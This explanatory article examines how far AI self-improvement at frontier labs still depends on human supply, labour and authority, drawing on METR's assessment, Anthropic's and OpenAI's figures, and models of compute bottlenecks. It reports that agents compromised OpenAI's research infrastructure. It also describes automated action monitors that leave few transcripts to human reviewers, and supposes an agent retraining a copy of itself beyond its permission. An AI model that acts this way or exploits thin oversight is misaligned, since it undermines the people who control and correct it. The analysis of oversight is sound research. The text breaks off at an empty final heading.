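# Human Consent in AI Self-Improvement and the Oversight of Training Resources

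## The self-improvement loop and three ways it can depend on people

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same work better. The idea dates from the 1960s. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, now use their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. People still supply the chips and electricity, do some of the research, and decide what to train and what to release.

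### The argument and the term

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes in full.

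Good's premises cover only the design of a better machine. Somebody still has to build it, power it and agree to run it. Alan Turing had already touched on this in 1951, when he suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*), though he thought that even then people should feel humbled.

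Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made a stronger claim about the feedback itself in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008). He argued that a process good at developing other processes, when turned on itself, should either flatline or take off explosively, and that anything resembling human-scale progress was very unlikely. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* explains the reasoning. A system that merely gets better gains in steady steps, while one that gets better at improving itself gains more from each step than from the last. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, illustrates the flat case. It can optimise its own code and run faster, but a second pass achieves little more.

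AI progress so far has neither flattened nor exploded. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that models complete reliably used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. This trend hardly tests Yudkowsky's claim, which is about a process that improves itself without help, because people are still involved in AI development.

In 2026 the term "recursive self-improvement" covers much more than a program rewriting its own workings. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) found that some leading companies count any AI feedback that goes into improving models, while others count only AI that does the job fully autonomously. Anthropic defines it strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor unaided, and has not reached that point. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term loosely, for AI systems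 helping to train their successors. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University, avoids the term. It uses "automated AI R&D" to mean any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, with "full automation" as the extreme case.

The strict definition excludes human involvement, so it can't be used to ask what part people play. It is more useful to keep the broad definition and add "full" for the case that needs no human work.

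### Weights, training and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine its behaviour. During training, a computer gives the model examples to predict or problems to attempt, measures how far off the result is, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. A training run is a computation that sets or changes the weights in this way. Inference is running the finished model with its weights fixed, whether for customers or for the company's own researchers.

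All of this uses compute (computing power), which engineers measure in arithmetic operations or in chips multiplied by time. Research compute is the part used for experiments rather than for the final training run or serving users. Once AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) do research, they use chips both for inference, which runs the agents, and for research compute, which runs the experiments they design.

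Better methods get more capability from the same chips, as Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explained in a video for investors that Willison transcribed. If a model takes 100 units of compute to train, a method with a fourfold "compute multiplier" can train an equally capable model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train one that would previously have needed 400. The capability gained from a given amount of compute is called algorithmic efficiency. AI research can raise it without new chips, which is why some writers expect a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which progress accelerates rapidly on a fixed stock of hardware.

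"Self-improvement" is a loose term, because when Claude helps to build the next Claude, its own weights usually stay the same and a training run produces a new set, the successor model. (An agent can also improve by changing its tools or instructions, without a training run.) The time from one model to the successor it helps to build is called the generation time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats it as the key to how explosive growth could become, because a period of accelerating progress would probably end once the generation time could shrink no further. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that later adjustments such as fine-tuning take much less time.

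### One turn of the loop

The self-improvement loop can depend on people in three ways. It depends on supply when people own, make or maintain something it uses, such as chips, power or data. It depends on labour when people do part of the work. It depends on authority when a step does not go ahead until someone who could refuse approves it.

*Toward an O*NET for AI R&amp;D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, is the most detailed public map of AI research and development. It divides the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and these categories contain more than sixty tasks. Toner and colleagues add the functions around the research, such as raising money and buying or renting hardware. Eight steps are enough to follow one model from idea to customer.

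| Step | Supply | Labour | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal | Very little | Researchers judge which problems deserve the chips | Managers set priorities and budgets |
| Write code | Inference for coding agents | Engineers direct agents and review changes | A reviewer accepts the change into the shared code |
| Run experiments | Research compute | Researchers pick experiments and interpret surprises | Someone grants access to a cluster, with or without a limit |
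| Gather data | Texts, recordings and ratings that other people own or produce | Staff and contractors select, write and grade examples | Owners license material; the company decides what to use |
| Launch the training run | A large cluster for weeks or months, with power and cooling | Engineers watch for faults and restart failed jobs | Executives commit the chips |
| Evaluate | Compute for tests | People design tests and read the results | Someone judges whether the model may go further |
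| Put to internal use | Inference for staff and agents | Staff hand over work and correct it | The company opens access |
| Release | Inference for customers | Staff prepare the product and its safeguards | Executives approve; the law may set conditions |

The loop closes at the seventh step. Toner and colleagues report that companies often use new models for research before releasing them, so a model can start work on its successor while customers still have the old one. Refusing permission to release a model would therefore not break the loop, at least for a while. In the longer term, release matters indirectly because customers' payments help buy the next chips.

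The first row includes both labour and authority. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still choose the research goals and which findings deserve more work, and they have the final say on enlarging, halting or releasing a system. This is partly labour, because people make these choices better than AI systems do. It is also partly authority, because the chips go to whatever the responsible manager approves, even if the decision is unwise. If an AI system could choose research goals better than any employee, the company would no longer need human labour for that choice. The manager would still have the right to refuse, but would have less reason to use it, and a company in a hurry might stop using it.

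### When the labour goes

Extending that thought to all eight steps gives full recursive self-improvement. It would still run on chips and in a building that someone owns, through an account that someone opened. Anthropic expects that the pace of progress would then depend on available compute and the discovery of more efficient methods, while people moved to oversight and verification.

There is already a small example of this. Brown said in the same video that moving Claude to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months. In 2026, one of Anthropic's models got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help, though Anthropic still had to get the chips from AMD.

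Dependence on people for supply could also end, but much later. Forethought distinguishes a loop in software from loops in chip design and chip production. Supply would stop depending on human labor only when robots could mine the materials, build the factories and operate them, though the factories would still have owners. Forethought expects chip production to be the last loop that AI automates, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

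Authority is a weaker form of dependence. Training physically requires chips, but a sign-off is a rule that people must be able to enforce, often by controlling the supply of resources. On July 20, 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, which gives each job its own separate workspace. Training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, fell sharply while the service was down. OpenAI later restored it with tighter restrictions. People could enforce the shutdown because the jobs could not run without a service that people controlled.

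Measures of automation can conflate labour with authority. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 4, the AI does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. A task could move from 4 to 5 because the AI no longer needs correcting or because people stopped checking its work, and the rating would be the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is more helpful here because it separately tracks how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company allocates its compute.

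### Saying yes, and not saying no

Authority also varies in strength. An engineer might give an agent access to a cluster and ask it to find settings that make a small model learn faster. If the agent launches a hundred experiments overnight, did the engineer consent to them?

Suppose first that the agent stopped before every run, showed the engineer what it would change and what the run would cost, and waited for a decision. Each experiment would then have explicit approval, meaning that a person knew what that particular step was and decided to allow it. The engineer would also have had to stay up all night to approve the runs.

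In the case as described, the engineer made one decision, in the evening. Giving the agent access and a goal amounts to standing permission, which is authority granted in advance so that later steps need no new decision. It covers the sixty-third experiment, even though nobody had thought of that experiment when the engineer went home. But if that experiment does something outside the goal, such as retraining a copy of the model that runs the agent, the permission doesn't cover it. If the cluster allows the step and nobody reads the log of it until the following week, no person has agreed to it, in advance or at the time, and people have merely failed to object. An outsider watching the cluster could not tell these cases apart, because in each of them the chips are busy and nobody intervenes.

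Standing permission is attractive because it saves time. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. Having an engineer approve every test would have used up some of the time saved.

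People's habits seem to be changing in the same direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced users of its coding tool increasingly let Claude run without approving actions by hand. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The data cover all interactive users of the tool, so they are only indirect evidence about people who build frontier models.

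Software does most of the monitoring inside Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, an automated monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. A second system examines finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and sends the 50 or so with the highest priority to human reviewers. These figures could mean that very little goes wrong or that people see very little of what does. They do show that when an action passes the monitor, the only human decision behind it is usually the original grant of access.

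*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and groups them by who validates each improvement. In the first group, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal judges the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In the third, a closed loop, no human reviews anything. Nearly all the papers belong to the second group. The survey also separates bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended self-improvement, where it can change the standard too. This matters for standing permission because a person who grants access for improvement by one measure has not obviously granted it for improvement by a measure the system writes later. The survey can include only what companies choose to publish, and the most advanced loops are probably inside those companies.

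Each dependence in the table raises two questions. The first is whether it is real, meaning that the process would stop or slow down, rather than carry on much as before, if people withheld the input or the approval. The second is whether it could serve as a check, which even a real dependence may not. Every training run needs electricity, for example, but a power company that sells to a data centre under a long contract does not know which run it is powering and has no occasion to refuse. An executive who signs off on a run may know exactly what it is for, but the cluster would start just as well without the signature.

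## The work people still do in building new models

Human labour is the part of the self-improvement loop that has changed most since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research their models now do, and in the autumn of 2026 an outside evaluator spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining the same question. AI clearly does most of the execution. It is less clear how much this speeds up progress, or what would happen if the remaining people stopped working.

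### What Claude does at Anthropic

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, calculated that if each line were as good as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's total output under every standard economic model he tried, but others at METR disagree.

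Writing code is only one of the eight steps, so Anthropic also tests whether Claude can run experiments. With each new release, the company gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result does not mean a 52-fold gain in real training. It is better evidence of how quickly Claude has improved at pursuing a goal set by someone else.

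A safety project from April 2026 left more of the choices to the agents. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed roughly 23% of that gap in about a week. Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with one another, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 an hour. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

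Choosing the next step is closer to what a senior researcher does. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It chose the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

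These were moments when the researcher had made a mistake. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a model took over every such decision, and each decision resembled one set or the other, it would beat the researcher more than half the time only if researchers went wrong on over two thirds of their decisions. A model with this record is useful as a second opinion, particularly for someone who is stuck, but would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

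According to a later figure from IT之家, the Chinese outlet that reported Anthropic's monitoring statistics, Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. That is far below Claude's share of the code, as one would expect if people hand over coding long before they hand over the direction of research. The gap may close quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

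### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures mostly measure how heavily its researchers use agents. At the beginning of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher hardly used coding agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). By September, the heaviest users were using more than $7,000 worth of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in a day. By November, the top figure was $23,000. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated the doubling time by fitting a trend to the researchers' usage, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers.

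Spending on agents is an input to research, and it can grow even when research makes no progress. At OpenAI, it kept rising during the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that followed the security breach in July.

Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex inference-related coding tasks. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028.

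### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of this establishes how much faster the models themselves are improving. Companies have often surveyed their staff to find out. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes the claim literally, to mean that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee could do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considered this very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and earlier evidence that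 people answer such questions badly.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much better evidence. METR assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff to the work between August 12 and October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

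Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised by a pace 1.3 times or 3 times the old one.

The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low,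 which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Including the newer, unreleased models makes a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely. Mowshowitz notes that from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though how much compute limits progress is a separate dispute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, the 80% estimate would mean that without AI it would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because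 each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the confidential details could help competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed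 their work.

An episode from August suggests why outside access is still useful. In its public risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

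The estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up seems a reasonable central guess for well-specified tasks, though the true figure could be much lower or higher. The estimate surprised people who had thought hard about the question. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### The sceptics

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argued in 2025 that AI would not produce an obvious acceleration. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, he wrote that laboratories treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for new data that looks almost identical to the tests. A steep rise in scores may therefore reflect only how many people worked on raising them. He also described research as messier than the tasks AI does well, because researchers look through data, develop intuitions and launch large runs on a hunch. When his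 team built a model called Tülu 3, a small dataset meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. He called this a lucky find rather than a result anyone could have reached step by step.

After METR's assessment appeared, Salvaggio (2026) made a related argument in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Companies use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and the benchmarks contain the same sort of problem, so getting better at these does not show that a model can do the rest of research. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design a study, carry it out and evaluate the results, and the researchers who had written the papers graded their work.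 The agents could build the experimental machinery but did very badly at almost everything else. They ignored feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

Lambert's forecast has held up less well than his description of research. If METR is even roughly right, progress at Anthropic did accelerate. Anthropic's explanation is that most progress never depended on rare insights. Ideas such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Between them, researchers make something larger, find out what breaks and fix it, work that suits Claude. Lambert's objection to benchmarks still applies to AECI, but it weakens the comparison between two periods only if Anthropic tuned its models to the tests more heavily in the second period.

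Salvaggio's objection is harder to answer, and METR largely concedes it by limiting its estimate to well-specified tasks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers reported "signs of life". Anthropic replies that judgment may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The rise from 51% to 64% on the next-step test is consistent with that, but the data cover only a few months and only moments chosen because the person had gone wrong. The agents' failures on open questions are a good reason to think that a company would lose a great deal by removing people today.

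### What is left, and how much it limits the pace

People at both companies set the goals, decide which results to believe, and decide when to abandon an approach. At Anthropic, they also review code after an automated Claude reviewer has read it. Anthropic says that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public site.

Even a small share of work left to people can limit how much faster the whole process becomes. The size of this effect follows from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate the gain from speeding up one part of a program. If a share *h* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster.

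A project might once have taken 100 days, with people spending five of them choosing what to do and judging the results. If AI does the other 95 days' work ten times faster, that work takes 9.5 days and the whole project takes 14.5, a speed-up of about 6.9x. Even if AI did its share instantly, the five human days would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 20x. That limit would rise to 100x if the human part were cut to one day, and fall to 5x if it took 20 days.

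The human share of the work can change. Anthropic found that once engineers could produce far more code, reviewing it became a new bottleneck, so human work grew along with the agents' output. Employees also came up with many more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. A company can shrink the human share again by automating some of the review or by reviewing less.

Amdahl's law also helps explain an apparent conflict in METR's evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but the models were improving only about twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both could be true. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

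Progress in capability comes from better methods and from more training compute. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If methods supplied two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

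Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so increasing output 2 to 3 times on the same chips requires 4 to 9 times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which they are now doing faster, and this raises the labour estimate to perhaps 10 times. Cotra calls this very uncertain. The polls are also loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji reactions. But a tenfold gain in research labour is compatible with a doubling of progress at the same company.

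### Whether staff could refuse

Researchers might be able to stop a company that needs them by leaving. Several people tried this, or asked others to, in the autumn of 2026. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that public attention to the risks of AI surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026).

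Coxon's resignation did not visibly slow anything. METR's estimate of doubled progress is for Anthropic in October, after Coxon had left. Colleagues, new recruits or agents can take over one person's work. Staff would have a veto only if enough of them refused together and the company could not replace them. The resignation did draw attention, which can put pressure on a company even when the lost labour does not.

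Another difficulty with Bengio's appeal is that it is aimed at people who care about safety. Robinson's job was reporting on safety, and a company can keep training models without the person who writes that report. If only the most cautious employees leave, the company loses more of its ability to notice a problem than of its ability to build the next model. Some of the people Bengio addressed have chosen to stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considers current models low-risk. The case for leaving is stronger if safety staff mainly lend a company credibility, or if so many leave that hiring becomes difficult. The second possibility is serious because a researcher inside Anthropic credited hiring with much of the company's speed-up.

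If half of a company's researchers walked out, progress would slow seriously but not stop under either of two models. If the human part of the work is a bottleneck that nothing can replace, as in Amdahl's law, output would fall by about half. In Cotra's simple model, experiments can partly make up for missing labour, so halving the labour multiplies the rate of discovery by the square root of one half, a fall of about 29%.

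Automation at first makes the remaining people more important. When a researcher spends the whole day on the 5% of the work that AI cannot do, each day of refusal delays what used to be twenty days of work. A small group in that role could do more damage by striking than a large staff could have done in 2023. But a small group is also easier to select for loyalty, pay generously and persuade. And if AI made every researcher ten times as productive, a company could lose nine out of ten and still have as much research labour as it had before AI, provided the rest could direct all the agents.

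The people who choose the next steps in building a model have leverage only as long as they choose much better than the models do. At present, a company that let Claude make all of these choices would often end up with worse decisions, so a walkout would hurt it. Once the models choose about as well, the company would lose little by carrying on without these people. A company racing its competitors might do so even sooner, accepting somewhat worse decisions to avoid having to negotiate.

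To refuse work, people also need to know what the work is. An engineer who writes the code for a training run can tell what the run is for, while someone who supervises dozens of agents may see only summaries. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code for five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

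## Whether limited computing power would hold the loop back

A company whose models did all of its research would still need chips to test the models' ideas. Control over compute could therefore give the owners of those chips leverage even after human researchers had lost theirs. That depends on whether more and better AI researchers could make progress with fewer experiments.

### Labour and compute in one formula

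Let L stand for research labour, human or AI, and K for research compute. Economists often combine two inputs like these with a constant-elasticity formula, which here gives the research effort F that they produce together:

F = (γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The formula raises each input to the power r, takes an average in which compute has weight γ and labour has weight 1 − γ, and then undoes the power. σ is the elasticity of substitution. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more chips per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes a product, K^γ × L^(1 − γ), as in Cotra's simple model, where both exponents were one half.

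Suppose the weights are equal and a company has 100 units of labour and 1 unit of compute, as it might after AI multiplied its research labour a hundredfold on the same chips. The table shows how much research output changes if the company loses half its research compute or instead doubles its labour. For comparison, it shows the loss for a company that starts with equal amounts of both. The middle row uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute.

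| Elasticity | Halve compute (labour 1, compute 1) | Halve compute (labour 100, compute 1) | Double labour (labour 100, compute 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −33% | −50% | +0.5% |
| 1 | −27% | −27% | +46% |
| 2 | −27% | −5% | +89% |

The elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute hardly matters while the two are in balance. A regulator that halved a company's research compute before automation and measured how much research slowed therefore could not reliably predict the effect of the same cap after automation.

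After automation, a cap on research compute could have a large or small effect, depending on how easily AI labour can substitute for compute. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, whoever controls research compute controls the pace of research, because halving compute halves output and no amount of extra AI labour can restore it. At an elasticity of 1, a company could make up for the same cut with 76% more labour. If its effective labour doubled every year, that would take about ten months, though the company would still produce less than if it had kept all its chips.

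At an elasticity of 2, a cap on research compute is nearly useless. The formula even implies that a company with no research compute would keep 83% of its output. That is hard to believe in a field that depends on experiments, which is a reason not to trust the formula far outside the measured range.

All these figures are for cuts to the chips used for experiments only. AI systems doing research also need chips, and in this formula halving both inputs halves the output at any elasticity. A cap on all of a company's chips would therefore slow a fully automated laboratory substantially, even if clever ideas could easily replace experiments. A cap on chips for experiments but not inference would do so only if the elasticity were low.

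### When the loop explodes

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this formula to the self-improvement loop. They imagine an AI that can do everything a human researcher does. The number of copies a company can run depends on its inference chips and the quality of its algorithms, A. Better algorithms allow more copies to run on the same chips, and the extra copies do research that improves the algorithms further. Everything except A stays fixed, so any explosion comes from software alone.

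Algorithms improve at the rate θ × A^φ × F^λ. Here θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ captures whether new ideas get easier or harder to find: above 1, each proportional improvement is easier than the last, and below 1 it is harder. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working side by side duplicate one another's efforts. Growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

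- if σ is below 1, when φ > 1;
- if σ equals 1, when φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1;
- if σ is above 1, when φ + λ > 1.

If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of research compute caps F, however many AI researchers the company runs. An explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier and easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because in that case a constant number of human researchers would produce an explosion too. If σ is above 1, F has no cap, and the additional AI researchers count in full.

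The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and the two inputs have equal weights. If labour and compute are substitutes, the sum is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 and progress explodes. If σ is exactly 1, the sum is 0.5 + 0.7/2 = 0.85, and progress continues without exploding. If they are complements, λ drops out and the sum is 0.5.

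### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do. If the price of compute falls relative to wages, the change in compute per employee then shows how readily companies substitute one for the other.

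The baseline version, which counts raw research compute, gives an elasticity of 2.58. This would make a software-only explosion at least possible. The other version counts the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments.

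The two versions disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages over the decade. By that measure, companies were substituting compute for staff when they shifted their spending towards it. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because the largest models grew so fast. By that measure, companies devoted more of their budget to experiments even as each one became more expensive, so they seem to have had no alternative.

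Neither estimate is reliable. If the raw-compute version were right, adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but it changed completely. The version with frontier experiments relies on assumed data. Companies rarely disclose research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was one third of training compute for every company in every year. Once the calculation also controls for training compute, research compute cannot vary on its own, so the estimate depends on changes in headcount, and the headcounts include operations and product staff.

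The paper describes the results of its robustness checks as "qualitatively similar", but when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements rather than substitutes. The estimate for frontier experiments stayed near or below zero in every check. This makes the evidence for easy substitution look weaker than it does from the headline figure alone, but 27 observations based on so many guesses cannot settle the question.

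### How much compute goes to experiments

The one-third assumption also conflicts with later work by one of the same researchers. The assumption came from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute that year, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs that produced released models. On these figures, OpenAI spent roughly nine dollars on other R&D compute for each dollar on final runs.

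The most likely explanation is that the two figures are based on different definitions of "training". Large trial runs and the training of unreleased models would ordinarily count, but Denain and Wu include only the final runs of released models. Their "everything else" category covers synthetic data generation as well as experiments. An error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity estimates if the ratio had stayed constant over the decade, but both estimates could be wrong if it had drifted.

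OpenAI does not seem to be unusual. Denain and Wu used the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and estimated the cost of their final runs from the size of the published models. By this estimate, final runs accounted for 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it drops to about 12% without that model's family. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

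A rule that limited only the final run would therefore apply directly to roughly a tenth to a quarter of this spending. The company could still use the rest to look for better methods.

### Davidson's case against a hard limit

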